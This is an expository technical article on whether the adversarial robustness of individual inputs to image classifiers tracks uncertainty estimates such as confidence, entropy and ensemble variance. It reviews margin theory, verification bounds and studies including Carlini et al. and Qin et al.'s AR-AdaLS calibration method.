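# Does adversarial robustness of individual inputs track model uncertainty?

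## How robustness and uncertainty are measured for a single input

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Someone with access to the network can often change the predicted class by altering the pixels so slightly that a human viewer sees no difference. Researchers have studied this weakness since 2013. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the procedure that finds it is called an attack. Most studies measure the share of test pictures whose predicted class an attacker can change while keeping the alteration within a fixed limit.

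That share describes the network as a whole, but robustness varies widely between individual pictures. A faint change can make the network classify one photograph of a cat as a dog, while another keeps its class under a change ten times as large. Attacking every new input would give some indication of how fragile it is, but Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, judge that this takes too much computation for live use. Several methods turn the probabilities that a classifier already outputs with each prediction into an uncertainty estimate, meaning any number that should be high when the prediction is untrustworthy. The hypothesis is that this number is high for inputs whose class is easily changed and low for the others. If so, uncertainty can flag fragile inputs before anyone attacks them. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers.

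### Two margins

For an input x, a network with K classes computes K raw scores, the logits f_1(x), …, f_K(x), and predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / (exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x)))

The gap between the two highest logits is the logit margin, m(x). One run of the network yields it exactly.

The input margin is a distance among pictures. Write δ for a change to the input, one number for each pixel value, and ||δ|| for its size. Then

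d(x) = min ||δ|| such that the predicted class of x + δ differs from that of x.

d(x) is also called the robust radius or minimum distortion. It is the distance from x to the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the top two logits tie. A low-robustness input is an unaltered input whose d(x) is below a chosen threshold ε. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) warn in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* that the two margins are very different despite sharing a name, and add that the input margin is often the one of practical interest.

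Logit margins are not always comparable across papers. Some papers, including the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), measure the margin from the true class, which makes it negative for a misclassified input. The true class is not available in deployment, so only the margin from the predicted class can be computed there. Input margins are also hard to compare because they depend on the network as well as the image. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, compared 12 classifiers of MNIST handwritten digits and found that a digit's margin in one network generally correlated strongly with its margin in another. The correlation was weaker on test images than on training images, and some digits that one network misclassified after a small change needed a considerably larger change before another network misclassified them.

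The size of δ depends on the norm. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each). Changing every value by 8/255 of the brightness range, a common threshold in this literature, gives a δ with l-infinity size 0.031 but l2 size 1.74. Changing only one value gives a δ with the same size under both norms. The ranking of images by robustness can therefore change with the norm, and a correlation found under one norm may not hold under the other.

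### Why nobody knows the exact distance

Most of these networks consist of ReLU units, which pass a positive number through (on) and turn a negative one into zero (off). Once it is fixed which units are on and which are off, the whole network is a linear function, and the distance is easy to compute. But the number of on-off patterns grows exponentially with the number of units, and no known method avoids searching through them in the worst case. Deciding whether a network withstands every change up to a given size is an NP-complete problem. Approximating the distance is also hard in general. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, for the l1 norm (the summed size of all changes), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n for n neurons, unless P = NP.

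Researchers therefore look for upper and lower bounds on the distance. If an attack succeeds with a change of size 0.3, d(x) is at most 0.3. The size of that change, called the attack distance, may overstate the true margin but can't understate it. The best attacks for this purpose look for the smallest successful change. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) describes DeepFool and similar methods as replacing the boundary near x with a flat approximation and moving x onto the nearest flat piece. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) works on the same principle. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead searches within a fixed budget ε for the most damaging change, which shows whether the attack succeeds at ε but doesn't measure the distance to the boundary.

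A certificate establishes a radius within which the prediction provably cannot change, so this certified radius never exceeds the true margin. Weng and colleagues' method Fast-Lin encloses each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative between two straight lines, then carries the resulting bounds through the network layer by layer. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the predicted class's logit and a guaranteed maximum for each rival's. The method then searches for the largest radius at which the minimum still exceeds every maximum. Randomised smoothing also produces a certified radius. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and derives the radius from how strongly the predictions for those copies favour one class.

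An exact solver, Reluplex, can check both bounds on very small networks. The table gives average l-infinity distances that Weng and colleagues measured on 100 MNIST images, each with a randomly chosen target class.

| Network | Best certified radius | Exact distance | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 units | 0.032 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 3 layers of 20 units | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
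| 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.034 | infeasible | 0.129 |
| 3 layers of 1,024 units | 0.024 | infeasible | 0.148 |

On the toy networks, the attack comes within 4% and 19% of the true distance, and the certificates reach well under half of it. On the larger networks, the upper bound is four to six times the lower bound, and nobody knows where between them the true distance lies. These figures also exceed the input margin itself, because they were measured to a random target class rather than the nearest one. Solvers have since become much faster, but Bosman and colleagues still found complete verification, which always reaches an answer if run to the end, too computationally demanding to give dependable distances for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe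 neural network verification as an open problem. A more basic difficulty in their report is that computers round numbers, so two programs running the same network can disagree about an input almost on the boundary. The organisers had to rewrite the contest rules for such cases.

In a study that correlates uncertainty with attack distance, an attack that overstated every distance by the same factor would not affect the result, because the inputs would stay in the same order. Errors that vary at random from input to input weaken the correlation. Errors that depend on confidence are worse, because they can create a correlation that isn't real. For example, an attack that follows the gradient of the softmax probabilities tends to stall where those probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, so it may overstate the distance specifically for confident inputs.

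### Numbers that stand for uncertainty

Confidence is the probability of the predicted class, which is the largest p_k(x). Low confidence means high uncertainty. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k, uses the probabilities of all the classes. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely.

Both measures come from a single network, and neither separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, a distinction that much of the literature relies on. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. For example, a scrawled digit may be a 4 or a 9, and more training data would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data leave several different models plausible and those models give different answers for the input. The softmax output of one network does not represent epistemic uncertainty separately. At best,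 the entropy of that output estimates the ambiguity in the data, and the quality of the estimate depends on how well the network matches the process that produced the labels.

Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires more than one plausible model. The simplest method is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) describe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. One trains several networks (they recommend five) on the same data from different random starting weights, then averages their probabilities. The variance of the networks' probabilities for a class measures how far they disagree. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation because it trains only one network. Dropout switches off a random subset of units at each training step. If it is left on at test time, each run gives a slightly different prediction, and a few dozen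 runs can stand in for an ensemble. A Bayesian neural network does the same in principle, by drawing models from a probability distribution over the weights.

Mutual information splits the uncertainty of such a crowd in two. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, give the standard decomposition:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

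The average entropy represents ambiguity in the data, and the mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two networks both give a picture the probabilities 0.5 and 0.5. The average prediction and each network's prediction have an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. Now suppose one network gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives 0.01 and 0.99. The average prediction is again 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69, but each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, so the mutual information is about 0.63. The confidence of the average prediction is 0.5 in both examples, so it does not distinguish between them.

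The formula does not separate the two parts of uncertainty as cleanly as it appears to. Schweighofer and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on a measure of predictive uncertainty. They repeat an earlier criticism that the average entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true ambiguity. In their own experiments, the degree of separation between the two parts differed greatly between familiar and unfamiliar data.

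Evidential models are designed to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single run. Instead of K probabilities, the network outputs K positive numbers α_1, …, α_K, the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is α_k divided by the sum of all K numbers, and this sum is treated as the amount of evidence. With two classes, the outputs (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give predicted probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. However, (1, 1) represents no evidence, and so high epistemic uncertainty, while (100, 100) represents plenty of evidence that the picture is ambiguous. A common score for epistemic uncertainty divides the number of classes by the sum, which gives 1 and 0.01 here. Whether a network learns to output small sums when epistemic uncertainty is high depends on the training objective and needs to be tested case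 by case.

### Three questions that papers often merge

"Robustness tracks uncertainty" can mean at least three things, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

The ordering question concerns only unaltered inputs, and is how well their ranking by uncertainty agrees with their ranking by input margin. Agreement is usually measured with a rank correlation, which ignores the scale of both quantities. Kendall's tau is the share of input pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means that the rankings agree on four pairs in five, and a tau of 0 means that they agree no more than expected by chance. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks. Both measures range from −1 to 1.

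The flagging question, which also concerns unaltered inputs, is whether high uncertainty identifies those whose input margin is below ε. The standard score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen low-robustness input has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen robust one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A stricter score is the false positive rate at 95% recall, which is the share of robust inputs flagged when the uncertainty threshold is set to catch 95% of the low-robustness ones. The two scores can give quite different impressions. If the uncertainties of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.9 means that catching 95% of the low-robustness inputs also flags 43% of the robust ones.

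The flagging question makes sense only if some inputs are robust and others are not. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that an attacker with a ε budget of the usual size can change the prediction on almost every input if the network wasn't trained to resist attacks. All inputs then fall into one group at that ε, but we can still rank them by their distances or choose a smaller threshold.

The attacked-input question is whether the model's uncertainty is high on the adversarial example itself. The answer depends heavily on where the attacker stops. An attack that looks for the smallest change ends at the boundary, where the top two logits are nearly equal, so confidence can hardly exceed 0.5. This limit follows from arithmetic, so low confidence there is not evidence about the quality of the uncertainty estimate. An attacker allowed a larger change can go further into the wrong class, and Chen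 and Liu describe a standard attack objective with a setting for how large the gap between the wrong and right classes must be.

The same papers often also study selective classification, in which the system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and refers the other inputs to a person. It is scored by the error rate among the answers it gives, so the aim is to detect errors. An image close to the decision boundary may be classified correctly, and an image far inside the wrong class's region is misclassified but robust. A perfect detector of low-robustness inputs could therefore still be a mediocre detector of errors.

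### Why uncertainty should follow distance, and how the link breaks

In the simplest classifier the hypothesis is exactly true. Let there be two classes and let the difference between their logits be linear, w·x + b. The boundary is the flat surface where this is zero, and the l2 distance from x to it is

d(x) = |w·x + b| / ||w||

In binary logistic regression, an input's distance to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ||w||, and the model's confidence in its prediction is 1 / (1 + exp(−|w·x + b|)). Since ||w|| is the same for every input, both measures increase with |w·x + b|. They therefore rank inputs in the same order, and Kendall's tau between them is 1.

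In a linear classifier with more than two classes, distance to the boundary and confidence agree only imperfectly. The distance to the boundary with another class is the logit gap divided by the norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and that norm varies from class to class. Suppose the runner-up trails the predicted class by 2 with a norm of 4, and the third-place class trails by 3 with a norm of 10. The distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so the third-place class has the nearer boundary. Confidence depends on all the logits, so the margin over the runner-up doesn't determine it either. With ten classes, a logit margin of 2 is compatible with any confidence from 0.45, when the other nine classes tie, to 0.88, when all but the top two have negligible probability.

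A deep network bends. Near x, though, a small change δ alters the logit margin by roughly the product of δ with the margin's gradient ∇m(x), the list of rates at which m responds to each pixel value. The most efficient change of size r lowers the margin by r times the gradient's norm. Setting the result to zero gives the first-order formula that Elsayed and colleagues use:

d(x) ≈ m(x) / ||∇m(x)||

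The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures δ. It is the l2 norm when δ is measured in l2, and the l1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) when δ is measured in l-infinity. With more than two classes, one computes the ratio for each rival class and takes the smallest.

An input's distance to the decision boundary is roughly its logit margin divided by the norm of that margin's gradient, so confidence alone does not determine robustness. Suppose a two-class network gives one input a logit margin of 4 and a gradient norm of 40. Its confidence is 0.98 and its distance to the boundary is about 0.1. A second input with a logit margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 4 has a confidence of only 0.88 but a distance of about 0.5. The more confident prediction can therefore be overturned by a perturbation about one-fifth the size. Uncertainty ranks inputs by robustness well when the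 gradient norm is similar across inputs, or when it varies less than the logit margin does. If the gradient norm grew in proportion to the logit margin, all inputs would be equally far from the boundary regardless of confidence. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent when ranking inputs by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin, their distance to the boundary. Whether trained networks have this property has to be tested experimentally.

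Confidence levels can't be compared across models, because the formula also makes confidence depend on the scale of the logits. Dividing all of a network's logits by ten leaves every predicted class, and therefore every input margin, unchanged, but lowers the confidence on the second input from 0.88 to 0.55.

*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) mentions a long-standing hypothesis that the boundary looks locally like that of a linear classifier. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) directly tests a close relative of the formula, a linear estimate of the distance between the boundaries of two ReLU networks. Over 200 test points, the estimate was typically accurate even for a network with 938 parameters, and its accuracy improved as the networks grew to 6.4 million. This is weak evidence for images that have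 thousands of pixel values and lie further from the boundary, because the test inputs had only ten dimensions and lay between the two boundaries, close to both. The linear approximation fails where the gradient at x is close to zero, because the estimated distance becomes very large even though the network may become steep a short distance away.

A firmer statement holds in one direction. Suppose that no logit gap between two classes can change faster than L per unit of distance; L is a Lipschitz constant of the network. A change of size r then lowers the logit margin by at most Lr, and it takes at least m(x)/L to bring it to zero:

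d(x) ≥ m(x) / L

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that, for any l_p norm, the input margin at x is at least the logit margin divided by its Lipschitz constant L, because the logit margin can fall by at most L per unit of distance from x. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) built a training method on the same relation in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, and *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) gives a version with a local constant that holds only near x. High confidence guarantees some robustness, because a prediction with probability 0.99 has a logit margin of at least 4.6, whatever the number of classes, and so an input margin of at least 4.6/L.

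Low confidence does not guarantee that an input is fragile, because the relation gives a lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example but no upper bound. In the two-input example, L must be at least 40, the slope at the first input. If L is exactly 40, the lower bounds are 0.1 for the first input and 0.05 for the second. The first input's distance equals its lower bound and the second's is ten times its lower bound, so the relation holds even though the input with the smaller lower bound has the larger distance. The lower bound can also be too small to be useful. One classical way to get an upper bound on L is to multiply the norms of all the layers' weight matrices. For the network with three layers of 1,024 units in the table above, this method certified an average radius of 0.00007, about 1/2,000 of the attack distance.

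The slope limit also constrains the margins of an input x and its adversarial example x′ together. Between the two, the logit gap has to fall from m(x) to zero and then by a further m(x′), the margin by which the wrong class wins, so m(x) + m(x′) ≤ L ||x − x′||. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) divides this sum of margins by the distance to get its ideal measure of slope. If L is 40 and the original margin is 4, the bound allows an attacker who can move the input by 0.2 to reach a wrong answer with a margin of 4, or a confidence of 0.98. A small L would force the model to be uncertain about at least one of the two inputs, but ordinary networks do not have a small L.

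None of these formulas covers disagreement between models, where the argument is looser. Networks trained from different starting weights have slightly different boundaries, and an input closer to the boundary than the gap between them gets different answers from different members of an ensemble. An epistemic estimate might therefore pick up a picture that is unmistakably a cat but lies near a badly placed boundary. But adversarial examples often transfer, and attackers routinely build them on one network to use against another. If the members of an ensemble share a weakness, they agree on the unaltered picture and change their answer together, so measuring their disagreement doesn't reveal the weakness.

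## Confidence and disagreement between models, ranked by attack distance

Two teams at Google Research made the first comparisons of attack distance with confidence and with disagreement between models, using image classifiers that had not been trained to resist attacks. In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) wanted to distinguish typical pictures in a data set from outliers. In *Improving Uncertainty Estimates through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked whether a network's probabilities are less reliable on easily attacked pictures. Both teams took measurements that bear on the ordering question, though neither set out to flag low-robustness inputs.

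### Five rankings of the same pictures

Carlini and colleagues scored every picture in five ways and compared the resulting orders.

The team used attack distance as one of the scores because they expected a typical picture to be hard to push into another class. They measured it with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest l2 change by balancing the size of the change against the gap between the top logits. Because the attack works on logits, it is less likely to stall on confident inputs than an attack on the softmax probabilities. It takes 10 to 100 times as long as an earlier measure of typicality, which counted the gradient steps needed to change the class.

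To measure retraining distance, the team trained a network on a set that included the picture, then continued training it at a lower learning rate on a separate set that did not. The score is how much the output probabilities for the picture changed, calculated as the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two lists of probabilities.

Two further scores come from an ensemble of networks. Ensemble agreement is the difference between two networks' probabilities, averaged over all pairs, and confidence is the networks' average confidence. The privacy score uses differentially private training, which adds noise and limits the influence of any one example on the network. The score is the strongest privacy protection at which the networks still classify the picture reliably.

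The five rankings correlated strongly on all four data sets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). Ensemble agreement and confidence were the most closely correlated pair, as expected, since both come from the same networks' probabilities. Attack distance correlated most closely with retraining distance on the three smaller data sets, and with ensemble agreement and confidence on ImageNet.

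Carlini and colleagues explain the match between attack distance and retraining distance geometrically. Both measure how close a picture is to the boundary, an attack by moving the picture and retraining by moving the boundary. Retraining distance also measures disagreement between models, since it compares two networks. But these networks share most of their training, so their boundaries probably differ less than those of networks that started from different random weights. Retraining may therefore distinguish between pictures near the boundary more finely than an ensemble does.

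This result is of little use for flagging new inputs, because retraining distance is defined only for pictures the network has already trained on. To score the test pictures, Carlini and colleagues had to train on the test set and then retrain on the original training set. A deployed classifier can't do that for each new picture, so only confidence and ensemble agreement are usable. Neither was the best match for attack distance on three of the four data sets.

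The team also asked 400 people to pick the best or worst example of a class from grids of nine pictures. On MNIST, 25% of the choices for worst digit were among the 10% of digits with the smallest attack distances, compared with 10% expected by chance. People and networks therefore have trouble with some of the same pictures. Part of the correlation between attack distance and confidence probably comes from these malformed or ambiguous pictures, for which low confidence is appropriate. A correlation over the whole data set is weak evidence about pictures that are obvious to a person but lie beside a badly placed boundary.

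### Does saturated confidence explain the difference?

Carlini and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to an input's distance from the decision boundary on easy data because it barely varies. Their MNIST networks gave most pictures, even incorrectly labelled ones, a probability of 0.999 or higher. ImageNet is much harder, so confidence varies enough to approximate this distance.

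Arithmetic supports part of this explanation. With two classes, a logit margin of 7 gives a confidence of 0.9991 and a margin of 14 gives 0.9999992. Doubling the margin raises confidence by less than a thousandth, which barely affects an ordinary correlation coefficient. A rank correlation still separates the two values if the computer can store the difference. In 32-bit arithmetic, any margin above about 17 gives a confidence that rounds to exactly 1, so all such pictures tie. Averaging over an ensemble distorts the order further. If nine networks give a picture a confidence of 0.9999 and the tenth gives 0.95, the picture's rank depends almost entirely on the tenth.

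Rounding explains other findings in the same study less well. Ensemble agreement uses the probabilities of all classes, including the tiny ones for the losing classes, which computers store accurately. Rounding near 1 should therefore hardly affect it, but on the smaller data sets ensemble agreement also matched attack distance less closely than retraining distance did.

The digit 1 is a bigger problem for the explanation. When Carlini and colleagues plotted the MNIST test digits by confidence rank and attack-distance rank, the 1s clustered at extremely high confidence and low attack distance. Lost resolution would shuffle the saturated pictures at random, so it doesn't explain why one class ranks near the top for confidence and near the bottom for distance. The first-order formula, in which distance is the logit margin divided by its gradient norm, allows this pattern if the gradient is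 steep around 1s. A plausible reason is that a 1 is a single thin stroke, so a few extra bright pixels turn it into something else, but the study didn't test that.

The ensembles also differed between the data sets, which confounds the comparison. The MNIST ensemble consisted of copies of one small network with different random initial weights, while the ImageNet ensemble consisted of eleven pretrained networks of different designs, from VGG16 to NASNet. A more varied ensemble may estimate attack distance better, regardless of how difficult the images are.

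A cleaner test would replace confidence with the logit margin, which has no upper limit. If saturation were the whole explanation, the logit margin would track attack distance on MNIST about as well as retraining distance does. Ngnawé and colleagues ranked inputs by logit margin, but in adversarially trained networks.

Confidence still saturates. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of when an image classifier should decline to answer, reports a mean confidence of 0.981 with a standard deviation of 0.074. A few low-confidence images account for most of that spread, and the rest have confidence near 1. Saturation therefore seems to be one cause of the divergence between confidence and distance, and differences in steepness between classes seem to be another.

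### Ten groups from fragile to robust

Qin and colleagues took the more direct approach of running the Carlini-Wagner attack on each test picture, sorting the pictures by attack distance and splitting them into ten equal groups. They used a ResNet-29 on CIFAR-10 (91.4% accurate), a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 (79.4%) and a ResNet-101 on ImageNet (77.7%). The attack succeeded on every picture, but it adjusted the trade-off between the size of the change and success only three times per picture. That is few for finding the smallest change that works, so some pictures probably ended up in too robust a group. Such errors would blur a trend if they were random.

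In each group the team measured accuracy, average confidence, and two quantities that need defining. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. One sorts N predictions into buckets B_1, …, B_K by confidence, finds the accuracy and the average confidence in each bucket, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bucket:

ECE = Σ_k (|B_k| / N) · |acc(B_k) − conf(B_k)|

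Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.97, and the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.70. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.046. The other quantity, which Qin and colleagues call instability, is the variance of the predicted probability over five networks trained from different random starting weights.

Confidence rose steadily with attack distance on every data set, and variance was much higher for the fragile groups than for the robust ones. On average, both uncertainty estimates changed in the direction the hypothesis predicts. The first version of the paper reports the same pattern on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

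Accuracy also rose with attack distance, and more steeply than confidence. Confidence exceeded accuracy in all ten groups. The gap was widest for the fragile images and almost zero for the robust ones, where the ECE was close to zero. So the network lowers its confidence on low-robustness inputs, but not enough to reflect how often it misclassifies them.

How much this overconfidence matters depends on how someone uses the warning. Flagging the least confident tenth of a batch depends only on the order of the predictions, which doesn't change when all the differences in confidence shrink. A fixed rule such as "refer everything below 0.9 to a person" becomes less reliable, because overconfidence lifts fragile inputs over the threshold. Calibration also compares confidence with accuracy, so it doesn't directly measure attack distance.

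ImageNet was a partial exception. Calibration also generally got worse there as attack distance fell, but the network was relatively well calibrated on the most fragile images. Qin and colleagues guess that the larger data set leaves less room for overfitting. They did not test this, and the ImageNet network also differs in design and number of classes, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

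A later theoretical result fits this lopsided pattern. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) derives a bound for a classifier with K classes:

ECE ≤ (K − 1) · E[exp(−m_ε)]

Here m_ε is a robust version of the true class's logit margin that accounts for changes up to size ε, and E is the average over inputs. With ten classes and a robust margin of 5 for every input, the ECE cannot exceed 9 × e^(−5), or about 0.06. When the margins are zero or negative, the bound is at least 9, which is uninformative because the ECE never exceeds 1. The bound holds for any distribution of inputs, so it applies to robust and fragile images separately. Inputs with large robust margins must be well calibrated, while fragile inputs may be badly calibrated, as on CIFAR-10, or quite well calibrated, like the most fragile ImageNet images.

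The bound is far too loose to predict the size of the error for an ordinary network as a whole. If a ten-class network misclassifies 8.6% of its inputs, as the ResNet-29 did, the margin is negative on each of those inputs, and they alone raise the bound above 0.77.

### Why variance adds less than it seems to

Qin and colleagues describe the link between attack distance and variance as strong and surprising. Some of it follows from the shape of the softmax function, so it isn't fully separate evidence from the trend in confidence. With two classes, a small change in the logit margin changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. If the logits of five networks differ by the same amount on two pictures, their probabilities will therefore vary far more on the picture with the less extreme probability.

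The fragile groups have lower confidence, so they would show higher variance even if the networks disagreed equally about every picture's logits. The close match between ensemble agreement and confidence in Carlini and colleagues' study also suggests that variance partly reflects confidence. Because the ten groups are sorted only by distance, they can't show what disagreement adds to confidence. That would require comparing pictures with equal confidence and checking whether those with higher variance have smaller attack distances.

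### Softer labels for fragile pictures

Having found that networks are overconfident mainly on fragile inputs, Qin and colleagues changed the training to correct it. They built on label smoothing. A classifier normally trains towards a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With Z classes and a smoothing factor ε (here unrelated to the size of an attack), label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class to

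t = 1 − ε + ε/Z

and gives each other class ε/Z. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the rest. Ordinary label smoothing uses the same ε for every picture.

The team's method, AR-AdaLS, sorts the training pictures into ten groups by attack distance and gives each group r its own target t_r. It also sorts a separate validation set into ten groups. After each pass through the training data, it compares the average confidence and the accuracy of the matching validation group and updates the target:

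t_r ← t_r − α · (conf_r − acc_r)

If the network is overconfident on the most fragile validation images, the target for the most fragile training images goes down. With α = 0.005, the value for CIFAR-10, a constant gap of 0.1 lowers the target by 0.0005 per pass, or by 0.1 over the ResNet-29's 200 training passes.

Confidence would probably have done this sorting less well, because a network that has fitted its training pictures almost perfectly gives nearly all of them a confidence close to 1. Carlini and colleagues saw the same effect on MNIST.

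The table gives the ECE in percentage points. The corrupted data sets contain pictures altered by noise, blur, weather effects and the like, at five levels of severity.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
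| AR-AdaLS, ten groups | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.90 | 2.21 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

The methods in the two adaptive rows adjust the labels by the same rule and differ only in whether they sort the pictures by attack distance. Sorting halves the error on clean CIFAR-10, cuts it by a third on corrupted CIFAR-10, and reduces it less on the other two datasets, so attack distance evidently helps identify where a network is overconfident. An ensemble is still clearly better on corrupted ImageNet. Applying the method to an ensemble's averaged predictions lowered the error to 4.4 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on corrupted ImageNet, the lowest figures in both comparisons.

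On CIFAR-100, recomputing the attack distances during training improved calibration slightly, giving an ECE of 2.3 compared with 2.6 for distances computed once on an ordinary network. Distances from another network therefore work nearly as well, which agrees with Bosman and colleagues' finding that a digit's margin in one network generally correlates with its margin in another.

AR-AdaLS also reduced disagreement between the networks. Average variance on corrupted CIFAR-10 was 0.116 with ordinary labels, 0.084 with label smoothing and 0.060 with AR-AdaLS. Softer labels make the logits less extreme, which brings the networks' probabilities closer together, so the variance could fall even if their decision boundaries agree no better.

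The experiment did not compare attack distance with other ways of sorting the training pictures, and any measure that picks out difficult ones might have worked as well. Related work suggests that the general idea does not depend on running attacks. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) smooths labels in proportion to each picture's difficulty, after finding uniform smoothing inadequate for hard examples in adversarial training. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) shows that variational learning, which trains a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set, has a similar effect without being designed to.

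*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) gives some support to the idea that difficulty is the common factor. It measures difficulty by the depth in the network at which the prediction for an input settles. Inputs that settle early have larger logit margins and larger input margins on average. However, the study estimates the input margin from the logit margin with the first-order formula, so the two are not independent. Both margins also vary most among inputs that settle early, so an easy input can still have a fairly small margin.

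### What ten averages hide

Average confidence can rise steadily over the ten groups even if confidence is quite weakly related to attack distance, so a steady rise does not by itself show that confidence can flag fragile inputs. Suppose that attack distance and confidence, suitably rescaled, follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.4, which corresponds to a Spearman's rho of 0.38. With 10,000 test images, each group holds 1,000, enough for averaging to remove nearly all the scatter. Average confidence would then almost always rise from each group to the next.

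But about 23% of the individual pictures in the most fragile tenth would have higher confidence than the median picture. The AUROC for flagging that tenth by low confidence would be about 0.72, and catching 95% of it would mean also flagging 78% of all other pictures. With a correlation of 0.8, fewer than 2% of the most fragile tenth would exceed the median confidence. The curve through the ten averages would rise in both cases, more steeply in the second, and a reader who sees only the curve could not tell how useful the flag would be. Qin and colleagues' averages therefore show the direction of the relation but not its strength for individual inputs.

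Carlini and colleagues found many individual pictures besides the 1s that networks classify confidently but that are fragile. They searched for training pictures that ranked in the top quarter by the ensemble scores but in the bottom half by the two boundary scores (attack distance and retraining distance) and by the privacy score. In the shirt class of Fashion-MNIST, they found a shirt that looks like a dress, others that look like shorts, and a number that could pass for T-shirts or pullovers. They call such pictures memorised exceptions. The networks had fitted them one by one during training, which made the networks confident about them without moving the boundary far away. About a tenth of the 5,000 most outlying training pictures in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 met the definition. A new picture can't have been memorised, so the problem should be smaller for inputs that arrive after training,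 but it still occurs, since the 1s were in the test set.

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, studied naive Bayes classifiers, simple probabilistic models that treat the features as independent within each class, on tables of medical, financial and other records. Their robustness score is how far one can distort the classifier's learned probabilities before the prediction changes, which makes it closer to retraining distance than to attack distance. On breast cancer records, a plot of robustness against entropy showed a similar wide scatter, so cases with the same uncertainty differed in robustness. Misclassified cases tended to be both uncertain and fragile. Ordering the cases by a weighted average of their two ranks was slightly better than either score alone at putting the errors first (0.9978 against 0.9968 for entropy, on a scale where 1 is the maximum).

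### Newer networks

Recent studies repeat parts of this work on more modern designs. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) compared the attack distances of correctly and wrongly classified pictures on a Wide ResNet and a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 and on a vision transformer for ImageNet. The wrongly classified pictures generally lay closer to the boundary on all three. This confirms the accuracy half of Qin and colleagues' result, including on vision transformers, which hardly anyone used for images in 2020. Testing the confidence half requires comparing attack distance with confidence for the same pictures. *ShiftGuard* reports a rank correlation of about 0.39 between a distance score and either confidence or entropy for a recent classifier, but it measures distance from an input's internal features to the centre of a class. A picture can be near that centre and still have a small input margin.

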